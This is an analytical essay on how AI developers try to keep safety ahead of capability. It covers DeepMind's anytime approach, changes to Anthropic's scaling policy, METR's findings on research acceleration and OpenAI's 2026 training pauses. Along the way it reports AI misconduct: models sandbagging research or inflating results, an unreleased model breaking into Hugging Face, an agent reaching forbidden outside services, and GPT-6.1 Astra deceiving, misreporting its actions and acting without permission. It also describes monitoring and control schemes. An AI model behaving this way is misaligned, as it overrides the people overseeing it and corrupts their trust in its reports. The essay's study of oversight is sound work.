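Suppose the laboratory adds 100 easy questions to the safety test, and both models pass all of them. The new model now passes 165 out of 200, or 82.5 per cent, which puts it above the line. A third scoring method divides each gain by the typical spread between models on that test. If the spread is 20 points for capability and 10 for safety, capability has risen by 1 unit and safety by 1.5.

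| Scoring method | Capability gain | Safety gain | Which rose faster? | Is the new model above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 20 | 15 | Capability | No |
| Easy safety questions added | 20 | 7.5 | Capability | Yes |
| Gains divided by spread | 1 | 1.5 | Safety | Depends on where the scale starts |

The verdict has changed even though both models are the same. Adding easy questions makes the new model look safe enough but makes safety progress look slower.

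SafeWork-R1 has the same problem. Its average safety score rose by 25.8 points and its average capability score by 7.7, a path of about 73 degrees. There is no fixed way to convert a point on SIUO into a point on an Olympiad test, so this angle does not show that the laboratory put too much into safety, even though the warning about rising above the line, taken literally, would imply that it did. It is also uncertain whether safety benchmarks measure safety at all.

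Capability and safety can be measured in the same unit by using Carlsmith's safety range, the highest level of capability at which a laboratory's safeguards are adequate. A model on the 45° line would have safeguards that are only just sufficient, and any distance above the line would be a useful safety margin. A laboratory that started below the line would stay below it if it rose at 45 degrees. If its model is at 60 and its safeguards at 40, raising both by 30 takes them to 90 and 70, still 20 apart.

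*R²AI* also proposes a procedure that depends less on the slope. Developers first verify that a system is within a defined safety margin. They then upgrade it in steps, bringing it back within the margin after each one, and infer that it will remain safe however many steps they take. If they detect red-line behaviour, they halt, redefine the margin and rebuild from a version they can verify. This is close to gated development and is the clearest stopping rule in the laboratory's proposals.

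The inference resembles mathematical induction, in which proving that each step leads to the next proves the whole series. But the inference works only if every verification is certain. If each is 99 per cent reliable and errors are independent, the chance that 50 upgrades are all safe is about 60 per cent. The steps also have to be small enough for developers to know what to verify.

### Google DeepMind's anytime approach

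Google DeepMind also depends on small steps, and has explained in more detail why it expects them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how the company intends to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. They considered it plausible that very powerful AI would exist by 2030, so they wanted an "anytime" approach, which the company could put into practice quickly whenever necessary. They therefore favoured measures that fit easily into current training methods.

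The alternative is to wait for methods with stronger theoretical guarantees, which might not be ready in time. If powerful AI arrives soon, the anytime approach at least gives a laboratory something to use. Shah and colleagues think longer-term research, including agent foundations and formal proofs of safety, also deserves funding, but they don't make it a frontier company's main plan. MIRI made nearly the opposite choice in 2017, when it looked for a replacement for gradient descent.

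The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. When a task is too hard for people to judge, one copy of the model points out flaws in another copy's answer, and a person decides which copy is right. Developers also search for situations where the model behaves badly and train it on those.

The second line of defence is designed on the assumption that this training has failed. The company would treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and monitoring its work. A monitor that uses little compute would check everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more.

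These defences are not interchangeable if AI is going to do alignment research. An aligned model would do its best to align its successor. A closely guarded misaligned model might be unable to cause a disaster, but it could still do poor research on purpose, which people might find hard to detect.

The company relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to address misuse by people. Researchers first work out how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and which capabilities that would take. They then set thresholds on tests for those capabilities and forecast when models will reach them, to allow time to prepare. A model that crosses a threshold needs tighter security and restrictions on its use. Finally, a "red team" tries to defeat these measures. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in more effort.

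The framework reached version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The framework makes Google DeepMind's promise much easier to check than Safe Superintelligence's, because an outsider can ask which threshold a model has reached and whether the safeguards held. But security and restrictions on use take effect once a model exists, so they don't by themselves keep a laboratory from training one it cannot align.

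Good procedures also don't guarantee that safety is keeping up with capability. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, assessed eight companies, including Google DeepMind. It found that the industry was struggling to keep pace with its own advances in capability and had critical gaps in risk management and safety planning.

Shah and colleagues write that a laboratory can argue that a model is safe by showing that it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. They considered this argument appropriate for the models of April 2025 but warned that it might soon stop working. If they were right, those models were safe enough largely because they weren't yet very capable. Once the argument fails, a laboratory has to show that its alignment training or its monitoring works, which is much harder.

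### The assumption of gradual progress

In their anytime approach, Shah and colleagues plan for the capabilities that could plausibly appear as developers scale up AI several more times, and leave superintelligence and other more distant possibilities for later. This is reasonable only if AI will not leap past the stage they have planned for.

Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability should increase without large jumps if developers increase compute and research effort gradually. Each new system then gives researchers a chance to test their methods and find mistaken assumptions before the next one arrives. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went from chatbots to replacing all human work in one step, they would very likely have missed some major problem. They also say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a different way of building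 AI replaced the current one.

Nate Soares compares advanced AI to a space probe that engineers may be unable to repair. His comparison is an objection to relying on such tests, because a model may become able to deceive its testers even if capability rises smoothly. Defenders of the assumption can reply that a model's first attempts at deception would probably be clumsy, so researchers would catch some of them. In Epoch AI's experiment, for instance, the models' reasoning showed that they were inflating their results. However, this reply holds only if researchers keep finding such evidence, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

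Gradual improvement in general ability can also produce a sudden change in what a model can accomplish. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 12 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds in 36 per cent of them, and at 99 per cent, in 82 per cent. A laboratory that measured only complete attacks could think it had plenty of time. Measuring the individual steps would give an earlier warning, but only for attacks that the laboratory had thought to break into steps.

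The assumption also does not limit how fast capability rises from month to month. Shah and colleagues allow for AI systems speeding up AI research, which would produce better systems that speed it up further. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to test each new level of capability. If each level takes six months to reach, the tests finish in time. If automated research cuts that to one month, the laboratory will have built three more levels by the time it finishes testing the first. The tests would come too late even if progress were continuous in relation to compute and research effort.

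Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. They expected the first gains to help safety and capability about equally, since both involve writing code, running experiments and preparing data. They found the longer term hard to predict, and said that safety might need more investment if automation favoured capability. The 2026 evidence that agents do best on tasks with a clear score makes it more likely that automation will favour capability, because much alignment research has no such score. If safety research cannot be sped up enough, the company must also slow its capability research for the anytime approach to work.

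## Anthropic: from thresholds to a call to slow down

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, but Anthropic was first and so has the longest record of trying to keep to a limit it set for itself.

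### Why a cautious company would build frontier models

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, and had led the training of GPT-3. They expected AI to keep advancing quickly whatever they did. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models:

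- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers who worry about future models have to know how a method's effects change as models grow.
- If large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

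Anthropic admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off, because its research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. It also kept most of its capability research unpublished.

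Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods were already nearly sufficient. In its pessimistic one, nobody could control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm. In a scenario close to the pessimistic one, the company might instead support halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if it might be in one of these last two scenarios unless it had enough evidence that it was not.

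The four reasons, like OpenAI's similar argument, support giving safety researchers access to large models more than they support building the largest. Some methods, such as debate, need large models, but Anthropic's automated researchers later did useful alignment experiments on a small one. Anthropic's decision in 2022 also shows that a laboratory can train a strong model and study it without selling it, although it is then difficult to find the money to train the next one.

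### The objection that Anthropic adds to the race

Each better model that Anthropic releases gives its rivals a reason to release their own sooner. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objected that the essay ignored both this effect and the company's own incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster, Matuschak argued, and Anthropic had not explained why it would resist.

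*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more specific complaint that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

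The financial pressure has grown. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. These commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing better models.

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic sped up its rivals, or how much its example improved their safety work. The objection is strongest against releasing frontier models, because rivals and investors respond to releases. It is weaker against training a model privately for research, though the model could still leak, or the company could be tempted to sell it.

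### Conditions on scaling

*Core views* announced that Anthropic would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 turned this commitment into a set of if-then rules. In an example from biology that Anthropic (2026) later gave, if a model could help people create dangerous weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would cover.

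Suppose a test shows that a new model could guide a science student through making a pathogen, and the filters that would block such requests will take another three months to finish. Under the original policy, Anthropic would have to pause the training of more powerful models until the necessary safeguards were in place.

Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The policy also led the company to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That month, however, just before the ASL-3 security requirement was due to apply, Anthropic changed a footnote so that this security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

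Anthropic had already disclosed smaller lapses in 2024, in its log of policy changes. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run other tests without some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety buffer that the policy called for to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

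### What happens when a safeguard is late

The table compares the wording of successive versions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original sentence, and the last row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Wording | What Anthropic does if a safeguard is late |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | It must pause |
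| 2.2, May 2025 | A commitment to acceptable risk, whether or not other developers did the same (as Anthropic later described it) | It must pause if interim measures are inadequate |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" (from Anthropic's summary) | It may pause |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Of its advice to the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | It may pause, and carries out its own less demanding plans |

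The important change is from "requires" to "remain free to". Under the first version, Anthropic had to change its policy publicly if it wanted to keep training without the safeguard, whereas the current one lets it keep training unless somebody decides to stop.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, introduced this arrangement with two lists. The first contains measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and the second contains stricter measures that it recommends for every frontier developer. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter list only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

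### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models exist by the time such trials end. The threshold for AI research had the same problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective.

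The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as models reached dangerous thresholds, but governments had moved slowly and put economic growth and competition first.

The third was that a company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place on its own. A RAND report described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

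These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

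*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, called the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

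In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this. A critic in the comments answered that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy if it had meant one, and that employees had never described the policy to him that way.

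The critic is right about the wording in the table, which includes nothing about rivals. Anthropic's reasons also support some parts of the change better than others. Anthropic has good reason not to promise security against the best state hackers, since nobody can yet stop them, but a company can always pause on its own. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests, and in the meantime Anthropic could have treated unclear results as positive, as it says it did with ASL-3. Only the argument about competition directly justifies dropping the pause, and it depends on a prediction about how rivals would behave.

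A gate is supposed to fix a developer's terms in advance. Anthropic's gate lasted 29 months, and Anthropic says it deliberately restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If a developer can rewrite its gate as its models approach it, little more than its reputation holds it to the original terms.

### A threshold for faster research

The policy still has capability thresholds, and the most relevant here concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. The first is that models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and even more acceleration must seem likely if the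 trend continues.

Anthropic explains the doubling with the example of a laboratory that, in a normal year, triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms. Together, these gains increase its effective scale ninefold. Two such years would increase it 81-fold, so progress has doubled when the laboratory achieves that gain in one year.

Doubling researchers' productivity is therefore not enough. If AI helped them improve efficiency ninefold instead of threefold, while computing power only tripled, the gain would be 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress in one year.

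METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has repeatedly examined Anthropic's claims about this threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

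### What METR found

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

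Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

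Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump instead of a faster trend.

The restriction to well-specified tasks matters for the question of order because much alignment research has no clear score. METR's estimate is evidence that capability has sped up, but it doesn't show that safety research has. In the margin model with *b* = 0.5, a laboratory that goes from speed 1 to speed 2 stops gaining margin unless its independent safety work speeds up too.

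### How much of the evidence is public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a disclosure that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

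That is a reasonable motive, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help others accelerate theirs. But according to Mowshowitz, the redactions also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take on trust one of METR's most worrying findings, that there is no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

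METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said a higher figure was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

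METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's partial defence, the company considered its private estimate more likely to be too high than too low, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but it concealed how close the company was to the threshold.

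A threshold of exactly 2 also requires more precision than anyone has. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the data cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If 2.03 triggers new duties and 1.97 does not, the outcome depends on who makes the estimate and how cautious they want to be.

### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic changed its position in a series of filings for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold.

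The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

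A company that waits for benchmarks to show faster progress will act late, because the research behind that progress will already be finished. Forecasts can avoid this delay, but outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence, and Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which models the company means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

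Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow anything. Its policy instead calls for a set of measures:

- ambitious research on security against the most capable attackers
- complete records of important AI development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by employees or by other AI systems
- systematic checks of Claude's alignment, including attempts to defeat the checks themselves
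- internal testers who find more ways round the safeguards than the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes
- public reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one independent expert

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. Its recommendations for the industry go further. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should present a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The argument should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic has not committed to meeting this standard unilaterally.

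The 2025 version of the policy had a similar threshold, for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress, and required safeguards once it was reached. A shortfall in those safeguards could have led to a pause. In November 2026, Anthropic at first said that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website two days later. Lotz reported a training delay at the end of the month, but the current policy leaves such decisions to the company.

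### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. He still dismissed the idea of a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now that researchers have today's models to study, he expects that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He wrote that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet,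 a network of hijacked computers.

He calls his proposal "pacing the frontier". Companies would continue to train models, but would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
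2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that each side complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anything down. METR's eleven weeks at the company suggest that such access can reveal inaccuracies in public reports. The evaluators found that one report had understated how close Anthropic was to its threshold, but they could not publish most of their best evidence.

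The rest of the plan depends on other companies and governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October filing that it would not limit its pace alone, beyond accepting evaluators. In his reading, Anthropic also made AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warned that it would lose to its rivals without it. The company is therefore asking governments to restrain a process that it tells investors it needs. These positions are compatible if every competitor slows down together, but they give Anthropic little reason to slow down first.

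Amodei is also too dismissive of what a pause in 2023 could have achieved. The weak-to-strong experiment by Burns and colleagues dates from that year and was informative even though none of its models was superhuman. A pause would have given researchers more time for such experiments. Amodei argues more convincingly that a month of delay is more useful now, because today's models display more of the behaviour that researchers want to prevent.

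### Would researchers use the time well?

Extra time is useful only if researchers can turn what they learn from current models into training that works. Two 2026 publications from Anthropic are relevant to this.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well, much as Tice and colleagues had found in pretraining. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results on separate audits did not.

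A laboratory in a hurry might choose the worse training method. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 40 per cent of test cases and 30 per cent of audits. Direct training lowers these rates to 5 and 29 per cent, while training on advice lowers them to 10 and 12 per cent. A company with only a week to spare might run just the test, choose direct training and release a model that is hardly safer. With more time, it could also run the audits and choose training on advice.

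The study supports Amodei, because experiments on existing models revealed a useful difference between methods. It also weakens the case Anthropic made in 2023, since the researchers did not need the newest model. But the study covered older models, and a near-perfect score on fictional dilemmas is limited evidence of how a model behaves during real work.

In December, Jack Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a note from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The general problem evidently remained seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their better methods.

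The two publications are consistent, since some training can carry over well even if most does not. They suggest that Amodei is right about how much there is to learn from current models, but they offer little support for his estimate of what a year or two would achieve. They are also mainly about whether good behaviour carries over from one situation to another, while a slowdown has to produce methods that carry over from today's models to stronger ones. Anthropic could test this by applying the same training to several generations of Claude and checking whether the benefit shrinks as the models become more capable.

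## OpenAI in 2026: holding back training

Anthropic's policy now lets the company decide whether to pause. OpenAI has a similar policy, and in August and September 2026 it twice stopped important training on its strongest models. This is the best-documented case of a laboratory delaying capability work, although most of the documents come from OpenAI.

### From the first incident to GPT-6.2 Astra

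During a test in July, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately stopping all runs of frontier models in its research clusters where the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then reviewed the rest of the work case by case.

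The next warning came from a test of Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" ability in cyberattacks. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of if-then commitments dating from December 2023. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Earlier models had reached only the "High" threshold. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework obliged the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

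On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, at most five weeks after the 7 August announcement. On 20 September an AI agent in training reached outside services it was not supposed to use. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training, testing and tool use for its newest models. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

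The 7 August decision is a good example of gated development. OpenAI had set the threshold years earlier and treated an unclear result as a positive one, which makes it harder to argue that a gate doesn't apply. But the first restrictions followed a break-in by a model whose abilities the company had misjudged, and a threshold gives little protection when nobody suspects that a model is near it.

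The July failure also had little to do with unsolved problems in alignment. OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous, but not all the other runs in which a model used tools. It extended monitoring within weeks and could have done so before the break-in, so the summer's delay was partly due to applying known safeguards late.

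### What waited and what went first

In August, OpenAI let each kind of research resume once it met the new security standard. Some training and testing of Astra had done so by 18 August, but a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. The company moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

That choice can change the balance between safety and capability without extra compute. Suppose a laboratory has four safety projects and six capability projects, and can move one a week. If it moves them in random order, both kinds wait 5.5 weeks on average. If the safety projects go first, they wait 2.5 weeks on average and the capability projects wait 7.5. Moving the safety projects first amounts to a short period of sequencing in a laboratory that otherwise does both kinds of work in parallel.

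In its August statement, OpenAI did not mention a pause in pretraining. The company could therefore keep building stronger base models while it held back reinforcement learning, the stage that turns them into capable agents. This was a reasonable place to stop in an emergency, because a base model that only predicts text cannot break into anything until someone connects it to tools. But stopping there does little to limit how strong the next agent will be once reinforcement learning resumes.

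According to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), the September pause covered OpenAI's internal work, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual. OpenAI said it would not restart the run where the incident happened. That run already penalised this kind of behaviour, so OpenAI planned a new one with more alignment training. Abandoning a run is a bigger loss than delaying it, because the compute already used is wasted. The decision also suggests that OpenAI doubted it could correct the model by continuing to train it.

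Oversight worked better than in July, in that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. The company considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones and said it might pause again as models improved.

GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI had already trained it. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it fell short of the company's standard in alignment tests. *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also carried on with tasks without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools even when this was risky.

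OpenAI had therefore made a model that was meant to work better alone but was less trustworthy when it did. This is only one model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that alignment will improve along with capability if researchers simply work on both. Because OpenAI stopped at the release stage, it also had a finished model that it did not trust.

Still, the decision had a downside for OpenAI. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed it shortly before its annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products. A company that treated its alignment tests as a formality would probably have released the model.

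### The price of the safeguards

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which it estimated at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its parameters. This percentage varies substantially between kinds of training and testing.

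Constantin overstates this by describing it as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute, 30 of them to run models that it monitors. Monitoring adds 6 units, which is a fifth of the monitored compute but only 6 per cent of the laboratory's previous total. If it monitored 60 units, monitoring would add 12 per cent. The 20 per cent that OpenAI once promised for superalignment was just as easy to misread.

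Monitoring is an ongoing safety tax because a laboratory that runs four times as many agents needs roughly four times as much monitoring. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards can improve along with capability. If that works, each new model will provide some of the protection it requires, but OpenAI will have to be sure that the defending models are aligned.

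OpenAI was also short of compute. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. Monitoring uses chips that could serve paying customers, so OpenAI has a reason to do less of it once memories of July fade.

OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks, and the rules it kept after training resumed probably matter more. In the margin model with *b* = 0.5, a laboratory at speed 3 loses half a unit of safety margin a year. If it stops all capability work for two weeks, it gains about 0.04 units, which it loses within four weeks of returning to its old speed. If it also does safety work three times as fast during the pause, the gain lasts twelve weeks. OpenAI stopped only part of its capability work, but it moved people to security and monitoring.

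### How a training run gets permission

In September OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a frontier reinforcement learning run may start or continue. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. The training team prepares a safety case. It has to explain how training will keep the model aligned, how the company will contain the model, and how it will monitor the run.
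2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the safety case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of a research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Once the run is under way, it stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm within a set time.
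5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to activate a plan for pausing all the runs it affects.

The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. After a serious incident, OpenAI must publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them, and it expected to revise them.

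The individual veto makes the procedure much more cautious than a majority vote would. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that a safety case is flawed. At least one will notice 87.5 per cent of the time, while a majority will notice only 50 per cent of the time. The veto also causes more mistaken delays. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a sound safety case 10 per cent of the time, the company will delay 27 per cent of the runs with sound safety cases.

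In practice the reviewers are not independent. They read the same documents, work for the same company and know which launch depends on the run. If they all tend to miss the same flaws, three reviewers with vetoes will catch hardly more than one would. The dissent report helps because it gives them an argument that did not come from the people who want to start the run.

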